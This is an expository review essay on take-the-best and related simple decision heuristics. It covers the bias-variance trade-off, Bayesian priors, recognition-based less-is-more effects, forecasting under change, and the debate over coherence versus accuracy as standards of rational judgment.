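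Lee and Zhang repeated this analysis with different cue orders, from one based only on validity to one based only on discrimination rate. In the Italian cities, no pair needed a second discriminating cue when the order followed validity and the calculation allowed for agreement between cues. Some pairs did when either condition was missing. The German results were very similar. In the American and British cities, these changes made little difference, and few pairs needed much further search. Lee and Zhang suspected that their lists of six or seven cues were too short to show an effect, but they chose not to add cues after seeing the results.

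A decision that further search won't reverse can still be wrong. Lee and Zhang therefore also compared take-the-best's accuracy with that of naive Bayes. The two were within 0.7 percentage points of each other in all four countries, and both got 74.0% on the German cities. A method that memorised which combinations of cue values went with larger cities reached 80.0%. Most of what take-the-best misses in Germany, then, naive Bayes misses as well, even though it uses every cue. (These figures all measure fit, and memorisation gains the most from that.)

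### Weak cues and misleading ones

In a 2000 commentary, James Shanteau and Rickey Thomas tested fast-and-frugal heuristics in "unfriendly" environments they had built. An unfriendly environment for take-the-best is easy to construct. Suppose nine yes-or-no cues all discriminate between two options, each has a validity of .6, and their errors are independent. Take-the-best uses one cue and is right 60% of the time. Tallying is right whenever at least five of the nine cues are right, which happens 73% of the time. If the cues always made the same errors, tallying would also be right only 60% of the time.

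Now suppose the first cue points to the right option only 40% of the time, while the other eight are as good as before. Take-the-best's accuracy drops to 40%, worse than chance. Tallying's drops only from 73% to 69%, because the other eight cues can outweigh the first.

A cue can mislead like this if someone has its direction wrong or if the environment has changed. Ranking a cue too high is a milder problem. Someone comparing American cities who first checked whether each was a state capital would decide about a third of the pairs on that cue and get two-fifths of those wrong. Airports are a much better guide, but she would consider them only when the first cue didn't distinguish between the two cities.

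### Who decides what counts as a cue?

Every result so far starts from a fixed list of cues, and researchers describe an environment by the number of cues, their validities and the correlations between them. Felin and Koenderink (2022), in *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness*, object that real surroundings don't come with such a list. A person standing in Times Square faces an indefinite number of sights and sounds, and which of them are cues depends on what she is trying to do. If she has lost her keys, she looks for things shaped like keys and overlooks much larger objects. Other species notice different things. A frog hunting crickets, for example, responds to a certain kind of movement rather than to the cricket itself.

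Felin and Koenderink use the German cities task as their main example. The researchers who designed it chose the nine cues in advance, and anyone can look up the right answer. Felin and Koenderink doubt that success on this task says much about decisions under real uncertainty, where the hard part may be noticing a small or hidden fact that matters.

Part of their criticism doesn't apply to take-the-best. They argue that research on ecological rationality took its theory of noticing from the study of the senses, where people notice a cue because there is a lot of it, as with a loud sound. But take-the-best's first cue for German cities is whether the city is the national capital, which is true only of Berlin.

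The objection to ready-made lists is stronger, because the theorems depend on them. If someone using four cues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 notices a fifth, independent cue that deserves a weight of 2, the weights after the first rise from a total of 7 to 9. That is more than 8, so the first cue is no longer certain to agree with the weighted sum. The theorems are still true, but they describe a set of objects as someone has chosen to represent it, so two people judging the same cities can be in different environments if they use different cues.

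Felin and Koenderink present this as a limit on ecological rationality rather than rejecting it entirely, and they accept that statistical rules can work well when the cues are given. Their alternative, which they call tentative, explains why a person searching for keys notices keys. It doesn't yet predict which facts about Hamburg and Cologne will occur to someone comparing their populations, or how accurate her answer will be.

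## Why can ignoring information improve predictions?

Take-the-best can equal a rule that uses every cue because later cues rarely overturn the first one. But that doesn't explain how it can do better, as it did against regression on yes-or-no cues and against decision trees on the German cities. The reason has to do with learning from a limited sample.

### Bias and variance

Suppose that a garden adds €20,000 to the price of a house on average, and that Ana and Ben each try to estimate this figure from a few recent sales. For simplicity, suppose also that half of all samples give an estimate of €0 and the other half give €40,000. Ana accepts the estimate from her sample. Ben distrusts small samples and halves his, so he arrives at either €0 or €20,000.

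Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average estimate over all the samples it might have learned from. Ana's method has no bias, while Ben's estimates are €10,000 too low on average. Variance is the average squared distance between a method's individual estimates and their own mean, and here Ana does much worse. There is also noise, because even someone who knew the true average couldn't predict exactly what a garden will add to the next house. The three add up:

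expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

If f is the true average and m is the method's average estimate, the error on the next house is noise + (f − m) + (m − estimate). Squaring this sum gives the three squared terms plus cross terms. The cross terms average zero because the noise and the estimate's deviations from m both average zero and are unrelated to each other.

These are the errors for Ana and Ben, in thousands of euros (squared below the first row), with a noise of 50. In the last two columns they have four times as many sales to learn from, which cuts the variance to a quarter:

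| | Ana, few sales | Ben, few sales | Ana, more sales | Ben, more sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible estimates | 0 or 40 | 0 or 20 | 10 or 30 | 5 or 15 |
| Bias² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Variance | 400 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Noise | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected squared error | 450 | 250 | 150 | 175 |

With few sales, Ben's expected error is a little over half of Ana's, although his method is systematically wrong. Ana's expected error is smaller than Ben's when there are more sales, because extra data reduce variance but not Ben's bias.

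Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same trade-off with temperatures. They fitted polynomials to samples of 30 days from London's weather in 2000. More flexible polynomials always fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple one, of degree 4, best predicted the remaining days. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3, so that they could measure bias exactly. A degree-2 polynomial predicted temperatures there better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10 polynomial could match the true curve.

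The formula applies to numerical estimates, whereas take-the-best produces a choice, which is either right or wrong. An error in an estimate affects a choice only if it changes which option is ranked higher. If two houses differ only in that one has a garden, Ana and Ben will always make the same choice, since halving a number doesn't change its sign. With several cues, variance harms choices when a different sample would have reversed a cue's direction or changed which cues prevail over others.

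### Ignoring how cues overlap

Someone who ranks cues by validity considers each cue by itself. She doesn't ask whether having a university still indicates a larger city once she knows the city has a football team. The correlations between the cues for German cities range from −.25 to .54, so she is ignoring real information.

Ignoring how cues overlap makes estimates of their validity more stable. A sample of ten cities gives 45 pairs. Suppose each cue discriminates in about half of the pairs it is applied to. The fourth cue's plain validity then rests on about 22 pairs, but its conditional validity, which counts only pairs the first three cues left undecided, rests on about three. One unusual city can easily change a figure based on three pairs. Regression has a similar weakness when two cues nearly always go together, because it has to estimate their separate weights from the few cases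 where they differ.

In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias*, Brighton and Gigerenzer compared the two ways of ranking in two artificial environments, where they knew the truth and so could separate bias from variance. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, and variance accounted for nearly all the difference between the rankings.

In one of the environments, where every cue had a validity of 1, ranking cues by plain validity was more accurate than ranking them by conditional validity. Such an environment could consist of 32 people of different heights and a series of bars, each higher than the last, where each cue is whether a person can touch a particular bar. Anyone who can touch a given bar is taller than anyone who can't. Someone who measures four people and uses plain validity considers each bar separately, so she learns the direction of every bar that separates any of the four.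 If she uses conditional validity, at most three bars decide all the pairs in her sample, leaving no pairs for judging the other bars.

Conditional validity did better than take-the-best in the other environment, even though its uncorrelated cues and noncompensatory weights seemed to favor take-the-best. The numbers from 0 to 63 written in binary show how this can happen. If each of the six digits is treated as a cue, their validities are 1, .75, .625, .563, .531 and .516. A small sample won't reliably show that the fourth digit is a better cue than the fifth. Among numbers that match on the first three digits, however, the fourth digit has a validity of 1 and the fifth only .75, a difference that is much easier to detect. So although noncompensatory weights remove take-the-best's bias, the right cue order can still be hard to learn from a small sample.

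Brighton and Gigerenzer describe ignoring the dependencies between cues as a bet. They think it often improves predictions in natural environments, especially when observations are few and noisy.

### Using every cue with a better prior

Ridge regression beat take-the-best on small samples of German cities, so using every cue needn't mean high variance. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that ignoring information is never the best solution for someone who can combine it with the right prior, meaning what she believes before she sees the data. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior. It treats enormous weights as no less plausible than small ones, so its estimates depend only on the sample. If her prior matches the environment, extra information can't make her predictions worse on average, because she gives it only as much weight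 as it deserves.

Parpart and colleagues built two families of models in which strengthening the prior gradually turns regression into a heuristic. The family that leads to tallying starts from ridge regression. A cue counts as +1 if it favours the left option, −1 if it favours the right one and 0 if it doesn't discriminate. Ridge regression finds the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights).

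This is equivalent to giving each weight a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a larger θ making the bell narrower. Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the person knows each cue's direction, which cuts off one half of each bell.

As the prior narrows, all the weights shrink towards zero. But a choice between two options depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so weights of .002 and .001 give the same choices as weights of 2 and 1. When the prior is extremely narrow, the data can hardly move any weight away from what the prior implies. Because the prior is the same for every cue, the weights become equal in relative terms, and the model makes the same choices as tallying.

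For take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues made one copy of the outcome for each cue. Each cue has a direct weight for predicting its own copy and cross-weights for predicting the other copies, and the prior shrinks only the cross-weights. With no shrinking, every copy receives the ordinary regression prediction. When the cross-weights shrink to zero, each cue predicts its own copy alone. If the cue is right in R pairs and wrong in W, its direct weight is then

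(R − W) / (R + W) = 2v − 1,

where v is its validity. For the football cue this is .74, and for the Intercity stop it is .56. The model chooses according to whichever copy has the largest prediction, ignoring the sign, and that copy belongs to the most valid cue that discriminates. The result is take-the-best.

The strong prior explains only part of this result. It removes information about how the cues overlap, but the model chooses by a single cue because of the decision rule that Parpart and colleagues added. If the model instead counts how many copies favour each option, the same prior leads to tallying.

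Parpart and colleagues tested two families of models, each with a heuristic at one end and regression at the other, on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest between take-the-best and regression. In every data set, the most accurate model in each family had a prior of intermediate strength and outperformed both the heuristic and regression. In the house-price data, take-the-best was more accurate than ordinary regression after 20 training cases but less accurate after 100. But when Parpart and colleagues supplied the cue directions, regression beat tallying, so regression's trouble with small samples comes largely from getting the directions wrong.

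This is a serious objection to the broad claim that too much information makes predictions worse. In these tests, the harm came from giving the information too much weight. Someone whose only alternative is ordinary regression may still do better with take-the-best. The two camps also agree on the mechanism more than their papers' titles suggest. A strong prior is a bias, and Gigerenzer and Brighton cite ridge regression as a method that introduces some bias to reduce variance.

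Parpart and colleagues found each peak by comparing accuracy on the test pairs, but a real learner has to choose a strength beforehand, and the best strength depends on the environment. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, made this choice less risky by pulling the weights towards a heuristic instead of towards zero. Zero is an odd starting point for cues that someone selected because they seemed relevant. For tallying, they pulled towards equal weights, and for take-the-best, towards weights that double from each rank to the next.

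After learning from 50 pairs, these models were accurate at every strength of prior across the same 20 data sets, while ridge regression became less accurate when the penalty was too strong. At worst, setting the prior too strong turns the model into a sensible heuristic. The heuristic does have to be sensible, because pulling the weights towards a scrambled set of regression weights gave no such protection. On this evidence, take-the-best is a good starting point for learning, and a person with more data can improve on it.

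Part of the dispute is about what makes a model simple. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, a 2025 paper by Dubova, Chandramouli, Gigerenzer and colleagues, distinguishes having few meaningful components from having little flexibility to fit different data. Ridge regression with nine cues has as many components as ordinary regression with the same cues, but it is less flexible, which is enough to lower its variance.

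Dubova and colleagues also describe a finding that complicates the London temperature example. When researchers fitted polynomials to data from a degree-3 curve, a degree-20 polynomial predicted badly, but one of degree 1,000 predicted about as well as one of degree 3. With far more parameters than data, common fitting procedures tend to produce smooth curves even when smoothness isn't an explicit requirement. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of variance. It is still unclear how well such models predict in entirely new settings. Dubova and colleagues conclude that simplifying a model helps prediction when the simplifying assumptions are reliable and harms it when they are wrong, so they don't prefer simpler models in general.

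### Not knowing how reliable the evidence is

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) tries to show that a Bayesian reasoner may have good reason to stop looking at cues early. He uses active inference, a framework in which an agent picks the policy with the lowest "expected free energy", a score that takes account of what the agent expects to learn. Bogdan's agent is unsure how far to trust its own prior beliefs. It learns something about the world from each further cue, which improves the score, but it also becomes more committed to a view of its own reliability, which Bogdan treats as a penalty.

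He proves that the agent should stop after a finite number of cues if it gives enough probability to extreme levels of reliability. Under a further condition, which he calls Descending Dominance, the agent makes the same choices as take-the-best. The theorem depends on treating commitment as a drawback, so it doesn't refute Parpart and colleagues. For someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, commitment isn't a drawback, and she has no reason to stop if gathering cues takes no resources.

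Bogdan gave seven language models 45 questions and varied how much reasoning they wrote out before answering. On questions without settled answers, such as one-off forecasts and moral dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. There was no such loss on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-to-large models, less certain in the two most advanced, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. The experiment is evidence about when language models should reason at length. It lends little support to the theorem's account of take-the-best, because a step of written reasoning isn't a cue with a known validity, and long reasoning can lead to wrong answers for many reasons.

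### Recognising fewer cities

The less-is-more effect in the 1996 contest comes instead from recognising fewer cities, and doesn't involve fitting a model. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio was larger. About two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly said San Diego. The Germans had all heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. The groups were tiny, but the mechanism is easy to work out with a larger example.

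Three brothers take a quiz on the 50 largest German cities, which make 1,225 pairs. The youngest has heard of none of them, the middle brother of 25, and the eldest of all 50. Assume that a recognised city is larger than an unrecognised one 80% of the time, that a brother who recognises both cities is right 60% of the time, and that a brother who recognises neither guesses. The middle brother's score is:

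| Cities he recognises in the pair | Pairs | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| One | 625 | 80% | 500 |
| Neither | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Total | 1,225 | 67.8% | 830 |

The eldest brother gets 60% and the youngest 50%. If the eldest forgot a single city, his accuracy on 49 pairs would rise from 60% to 80%, giving him about ten more right answers. Under these assumptions, the best number of cities to recognise is 30, which gives 68.2%. The effect occurs only if recognition is a better guide than whatever else a person knows about the cities.

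In *Is less knowledge better than more?*, a commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer's précis, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) disputes the conclusion that ignorance makes people smart. He distinguishes total knowledge from knowledge relevant to the question. The eldest brother knows more about German cities overall, but the middle brother knows which of two cities is more recognisable to him and that recognisable cities tend to be larger. If the quiz were about rainfall and he had no idea how recognition relates to it, his ignorance of half the cities wouldn't help him.

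Goldman accepts the calculations but rightly objects to their interpretation. When the eldest brother learned the other 25 names, he lost a useful distinction. If he could remember which 25 cities he had heard of first, he could use that as his cue in the 625 mixed pairs and his other knowledge in the remaining 600. He would then score 70%, more than either of his brothers, so the extra knowledge would help him if he kept the old knowledge too. But people seldom remember the order in which they learned names, so learning more of them can still lower their scores.

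### Forecasting when the world changes

So far the new cases have come from the same environment as the old ones. If the environment changes, even a large amount of old data can mislead. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) examines the example of Google Flu Trends, which used people's web searches to estimate the percentage of visits to American doctors that were for flu. Its engineers picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. It did very well on the following year's data, then missed the swine flu outbreak in 2009. Google enlarged the model to about 160 variables, but it then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google closed it in 2015 after two more revisions.

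Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single number. The rule predicts that this week's percentage of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's, as reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The choice of number mattered, because using the figure from the same time a year earlier gave an error of 0.73.

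Researchers suggest several reasons why Google's flu model predicted less accurately than the one-number rule. Google's engineers had trained the model on years in which flu came in winter, but swine flu arrived in the summer. People who aren't ill also search for flu because it is in the news. The one-number rule follows any outbreak a week late, whatever the season. It also estimates nothing from past data, so it has no variance, which is the error that comes from estimates changing with the data sample. Google kept its algorithm secret, so we don't know how much of its model's error was due to variance.

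The comparison favours simplicity less strongly than it appears to. A regression that predicted this week's figure from last week's, with two parameters updated every week, did as well as the rule. The official figures are also revised later, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first releases. In the weeks for which first releases were available, the average error using them was 0.27 for the rule, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. Google's model still had the largest error, but estimating two parameters now gave slightly better predictions than the rule.

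Last week's official figure comes out on a Friday, so someone who wanted an estimate on Monday would have had to use an older one. Google Flu Trends didn't depend on that reporting schedule. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also didn't test a forecast that combined the official figures with the searches, as David Lazer and colleagues had tried in 2014. Their result shows that one recent, relevant number can predict better than many less relevant ones, but not whether adding the searches could have improved the forecast.

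Shops and airlines face a similar problem when they predict which customers will buy again. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a study by Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim of a rule that managers already used. The rule treats customers as lost if they have bought nothing for nine months. It misclassified 23% of an airline's customers and 17% of a clothing firm's, while a standard statistical model misclassified 27% and 25%. The two methods tied for an online CD shop. The rule has no parameters to fit, but the nine-month cutoff came from managers who had spent years watching their customers.

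## By what standard is one decision rule better than another?

Nearly every comparison so far has counted right answers. Much research on reasoning instead tests whether a person's judgments are consistent with one another. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished these standards as correspondence, or success in the world (such as picking the larger city), and coherence, or consistency with logic and probability. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) discusses Hammond's claim that people can look competent by one standard and incompetent by the other.

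Todd and Gigerenzer give the example of someone who is 95% sure that Elvis is alive and 5% sure that he is dead. These beliefs are coherent, because they add up to 100%, but wrong. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, add the opposite case, a person who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it doesn't. Her beliefs are incoherent, because they add up to 100.9%, but she would still support the right treatment. A coherent denial that HIV causes AIDS is far more harmful. The paper cites an estimate that about 330,000 people died because the South African government held such a belief and delayed treatment.

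In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) traces coherence's status as a standard in economics to the Cold War, when consistency axioms and Bayesian updating became the field's foundation. The heuristics-and-biases program later treated these principles as a universal norm for individual decisions. Todd and Gigerenzer rejected that norm, writing that "the function of heuristics is not to be coherent". They proposed judging heuristics by their accuracy, speed and frugality.

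The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that we should be able to tell whether an action is rational before we know how it turns out. Todd and Gigerenzer replied that evolution and learning both select by outcomes. A more direct answer is that they judge a rule by how well it does across a whole reference class. Someone who picks Cologne over Hamburg as the larger city because of its licence plate is wrong, but the cue is right in 75% of the pairs where it discriminates. She can know that figure before she learns the two populations.

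### How much accuracy is a saved cue worth?

A person's beliefs must satisfy every rule of logic and probability to be fully coherent, but accuracy, speed and frugality can be traded against each other. No trade was necessary in the 1999 contest on 20 data sets, where take-the-best beat regression on yes-or-no cues in both accuracy and frugality. It therefore wins that comparison however much frugality matters relative to accuracy.

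Naive Bayes was two percentage points more accurate than take-the-best, but it used every cue, while take-the-best used 5.3 fewer. Take-the-best is therefore the better rule only if saving a cue is worth more than about 0.4 points of accuracy. The data can't show how much a cue is worth to the person deciding.

The Minimalist was 65% accurate using an average of 2.2 cues. Compared with take-the-best, it saves only a fifth of a cue and loses six points of accuracy, so it would be better only if saving a cue were worth more than 30 points. But then tossing a coin would be better still, because it gets 50% without looking up any cues. So if every saved cue is worth the same, the Minimalist is never the best choice on accuracy and frugality alone.

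If prior knowledge is included as a third standard, take-the-best no longer beats the Minimalist or tallying on every standard, because it needs a ranking of the cues and they do not. Todd and Gigerenzer's statement about their results that "no tradeoff need be considered" holds only when take-the-best is compared with certain rivals on a short list of standards.

Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, points out that "success" is unclear until someone states the goal. He finds no general definition in Todd and Gigerenzer's work. In their experiments, they assume that a method is more successful the more right answers it gives and the less search and computation it takes. This standard ranks the methods only partially, because it doesn't specify how many right answers a given amount of search is worth.

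### Choosing a flat or a job

An inference about which of two cities is larger can be checked against the facts, but a preference between two flats to rent may have no right answer. This is why Payne, Bettman and Johnson used the weighted additive rule as their standard of accuracy, which meant that no heuristic could score higher than that rule.

Shanteau and Thomas used the same standard when they found that one-reason rules did badly in "unfriendly" environments, where some cues are negatively correlated. Todd and Gigerenzer replied with preliminary results from scoring the rules against real-world answers instead. By that measure, take-the-best could match or slightly beat a weighted additive rule in unfriendly environments too.

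Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats and gives quiet a weight of 4, low rent 3 and good light 2. One flat is quiet but expensive and dark, and the other is noisy but cheap and bright. The weighted additive rule picks the noisy flat, by 5 to 4. If she decides by the most important feature alone, she picks the quiet one, which counts as an error under Payne and colleagues' scoring. But her weights were an estimate of what would suit her. If she would have learned after a year that noise bothers her more than she expected, and that quiet should have had a weight of 6, the quiet flat was the better choice.

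"Best" can therefore mean at least two things. The weighted additive rule is best by definition if the standard is whatever follows from her present weights. But if the standard is how happy she will be with the flat in a year, choosing becomes an inference, and a simple rule could do better. Judging other people's preferences is also an inference. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, David Thorstad imagines someone buying breakfast cereal for her Aunt Edna. The shopper can be wrong about which brand Edna would prefer, even though Edna's own preference is a matter of taste.

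Choosing a job is harder, because it may not be clear which features matter. The psychologist Robert Sternberg read the 1999 book on simple heuristics while deciding whether to leave Yale, and he reported that he still didn't know what to do. He couldn't say what the attributes were, let alone their weights, and the choice also affected other people. The standard theory, maximising expected utility, may be no more helpful. Todd and Gigerenzer tell of a philosopher who was agonising over a job offer. When a colleague advised him to maximise his expected utility, as the philosopher always recommended in his own writing, he objected that this decision was serious.

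They suggested that Sternberg could search for reasons for two months and then decide by the most important one. They argued that some reasons, such as the intellectual quality of a department and the tears of one's children, can't be measured in a common unit and added up. If they are right, the weighted additive rule can't be the standard for such a choice. But they gave no evidence in their reply that this procedure leads to better jobs, and Sternberg would still have to decide which reason is the most important.

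Coherence can't be applied as a standard without knowing what a person wants, even where no outside answer exists and coherence looks like the natural standard. Todd and Gigerenzer accept that research on preferences invites its use. Arkes and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left but would have taken an apple if there had been two. This breaks a common rule of consistency, that adding an option should not reverse the choice between the others. Yet the guest consistently follows a sensible principle of leaving the last piece for someone else. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals or values.

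### Answers that go in a circle

City sizes are a clearer test of coherence, because no set of populations can make A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. The Minimalist can give exactly those answers. Suppose three cities each have one positive value:

| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| City B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| City C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A person using the Minimalist draws a new random cue order for each question, so her choices can form a cycle. She may pick A over B because she checks cue 1 before cue 2, B over C because she checks cue 2 before cue 3, and C over A because she checks cue 3 before cue 1.

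Each comparison is in effect a coin toss between two cues, so the three questions have eight equally likely sets of answers. Two of the eight are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), so the probability of a circular set is one in four. With take-the-best, she uses the same cue order every time. If the order is 1, 2, 3, she picks A over B, B over C, and A over C.

A circle guarantees at least one mistake, but a consistent ranking can contain more. If the true order is A, B, C, the circle described above gets two of the three pairs right, while someone who consistently ranks the cities C, B, A gets none right. Avoiding circles therefore removes one sign of error but doesn't make the answers accurate.

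Todd and Gigerenzer cite an experiment by Martin Lages and colleagues in which people compared the populations of many pairs of cities. The participants' answers contained about 10% of the maximum possible number of circles. When the researchers compared participants two at a time, the one with more circles was also more accurate in about a third of cases, so consistency was probably some guide to accuracy in this experiment, though not a dependable one.

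### Can an opponent exploit inconsistency?

Colin Allen's commentary on the précis gives a practical reason to care about coherence. He distinguishes passive environments, which don't respond to how one person decides, from those that contain other agents. The link between a fruit's colour and its food value won't change in the short run because one person relies on it. But a rival who knows how that person decides can choose which questions she faces. Allen argues that failures of logic or probability give the rival more ways to exploit her, so competition may have favoured people who come closer to ideal reasoning.

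In his own example, a rival keeps choosing pairs for which the university cue fails. Someone using take-the-best can lose just as badly this way even if her answers are consistent and never circular. To protect herself, she has to notice that her rival isn't choosing the pairs at random, and checking her answers for circularity wouldn't help her notice this.

Circular answers create a different weakness. Suppose the person who said A > B, B > C and C > A is at least 75% sure of each answer. She should then be willing to stake €3 to win €1 on each. At most two of the answers can be right, so she wins at most €2 and loses at least €3, whatever the populations are. The guaranteed loss depends on the odds. If she staked €1 to win €1, she could come out ahead by getting two answers right.

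Todd and Gigerenzer replied to Allen that logical behaviour can also be exploited, because it makes a person predictable. Prey animals, for example, may escape by moving erratically. The Minimalist's random search makes it harder for an opponent to know which cue will decide a question, but it also produces the circles that an opponent could bet against.

The classic worry about inconsistent preferences is the "money pump", in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A keeps paying for one more trade around the circle. Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that this happens and found 107 articles on the subject, but none demonstrated that a real person had been exploited this way.

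They also looked for losses caused by preference reversals, in which a person's choices conflict with the prices she sets. For example, she may choose a lottery ticket with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but price the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the large-prize ticket for $5, swap it for the one she prefers, and buy that one back for $3. She then has no ticket and $2 less than she started with.

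Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether they cost people anything. In one, by Todd Cherry and colleagues, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of this kind of trading. In another, by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In the third, all but two of 54 participants almost gave up the inconsistency. In the fourth, reversals remained about as common but cost people less.

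Arkes and colleagues take this as evidence that people quickly learn to avoid harmful incoherence. That is a good reply to the fear that incoherent people can be exploited endlessly. But the experiments also support Allen, since people became more consistent once a trader could profit from their inconsistency. As Arkes and colleagues acknowledge, a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm isn't evidence that it does none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or found none and been unable to publish the result.

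Outside the laboratory, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied beliefs about the PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer. Arkes and colleagues report that the participants were 125 academics, almost all of them economists. The consistency of their probability estimates was uncorrelated with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. However, men's beliefs about the test's pros and cons didn't explain whether they had taken it. The study therefore gives no sign that inconsistency led to worse decisions, but it also can't show that accurate beliefs led to better ones.

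### Giving up consistency for accuracy

Many philosophers think that a person with limited time and memory should still be as coherent as she can. Thorstad argues that this can be bad advice, because people often have to choose between more coherent and more accurate ways of thinking.

Ignoring small differences can make choices circular, as with the Olympic medals, but one of his examples shows why someone might accept that risk. A car buyer looks first for an automatic transmission and then for the lowest price. She will buy the cheapest automatic even if a slightly more expensive one is much safer. She can improve her rule by ignoring price differences under $1,000 and comparing safety ratings instead. But suppose car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and C costs $17,800 and has one. She now prefers A to B and B to C because they are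 safer, and C to A because it is $1,200 cheaper.

Thorstad proposes a similar change to take-the-best. Instead of stopping at the first cue that discriminates, a person could go on until one city is two cues ahead. A single unusual feature would then no longer decide the question. In his example the cues can take three values:

| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
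| City A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| City B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| City C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C beats A because it is two cues ahead after the second cue. B starts one cue behind C but beats it by being two ahead after the fourth, and A beats B by being two ahead after the fifth. These choices form a circle, which ordinary take-the-best avoids by ranking C first, B second and A third.

The example proves that the longer search can produce circles, but not that it makes the answers more accurate. Thorstad expects an improvement because the rule approaches tallying as the required lead grows, and tallying often does about as well as regression. On the 20 data sets, though, tallying was two points less accurate than take-the-best. With yes-or-no cues, tallying also gives each city a single score, so it can't produce a circle unless it has to guess. For inferences like these, he has not yet shown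 that greater accuracy requires giving up coherence. His argument is more convincing for the car buyer, who has an obvious reason to care about safety.

### Why does a successful rule succeed?

Chater and colleagues argue that the theory of rationality still needs probability theory, even if take-the-best can succeed without calculating probabilities. They distinguish rational calculation, in which a mind works through the mathematics, from rational description, in which it behaves roughly as it would if it had done so. Aerodynamics helps to explain the shape of a bird's wing, although birds do not calculate the best shape. Similarly, economists and biologists can describe behaviour as close to optimal without supposing that people or animals work out the optimum.

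On this view, finding that a simple rule works is the start of an explanation. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a 1972 model of how animals learn which events go together, worked well before anyone could explain why. Later researchers showed that its results approach those of a probabilistic analysis of cause and effect. Chater and colleagues see Martignon and Hoffrage's theorem about noncompensatory weights as the same kind of explanation for take-the-best.

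Explaining why a decision rule works in a particular environment requires specifying the goal and the environment, then analysing how the rule achieves the goal. Natural selection may explain why people have rules that work, but it can't replace this analysis because it doesn't explain what makes a particular rule work in a particular environment.

Chater and colleagues also point out that regression isn't a law of rational thought. It assumes that the effects of the cues add up, which is true only in some environments. A heuristic that beats regression therefore doesn't refute probability theory. However, they accept that the case against unlimited calculation does apply to theories in which the mind reasons by formal logic, since many of the necessary calculations would take far too long.

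Their argument succeeds in defending probability theory as a tool for studying rules, since validity is itself a conditional probability and the bias–variance formula is ordinary statistics. But it doesn't follow that a rule's answers must be coherent. Probability theory can explain both how accurate the Minimalist is and how often it will contradict itself on three cities. Whether those contradictions matter depends on what the person using the rule wants from her answers.

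### Success as a norm

Schurz makes that dependence on goals explicit. He favours accounts of rationality based on success over those based on intuitions about correct reasoning, but he denies that this makes rationality a purely factual matter. It is a fact that take-the-best beat regression in a certain test. To conclude that someone should use it, we also need a premise about what she is trying to achieve, and the rule has to be a necessary or optimal means to that end.

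This could make rationality relative to whatever a person wants. Schurz replies that accurate predictions help with almost any goal, because choosing an action requires predicting its results. He allows an exception for beliefs that help whether or not they are true, such as a patient's confidence in a sleeping pill.

Coherence plays only a small role in this account. Schurz imagines a gambler who would bet at even odds that a normal die will land on six, and would just as willingly bet at even odds that it won't. Her probabilities are coherent, since both are one half, and no combination of bets at her odds guarantees a loss. But everyone accepts her bet on six, and nobody accepts her bet against it. She loses five times out of six, an average of two-thirds of her stake per roll, and coherence doesn't keep her from going broke.

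The success standard also has a problem when environments change. Simple instructions specifying the best method for every environment would amount to one universally best method, which researchers on ecological rationality say doesn't exist. Schurz agrees, citing proofs that no method of prediction is the best of all possible methods in every environment. He therefore sets a lower standard for choosing between methods, which is to do as well in the long run as the best method a person has available.

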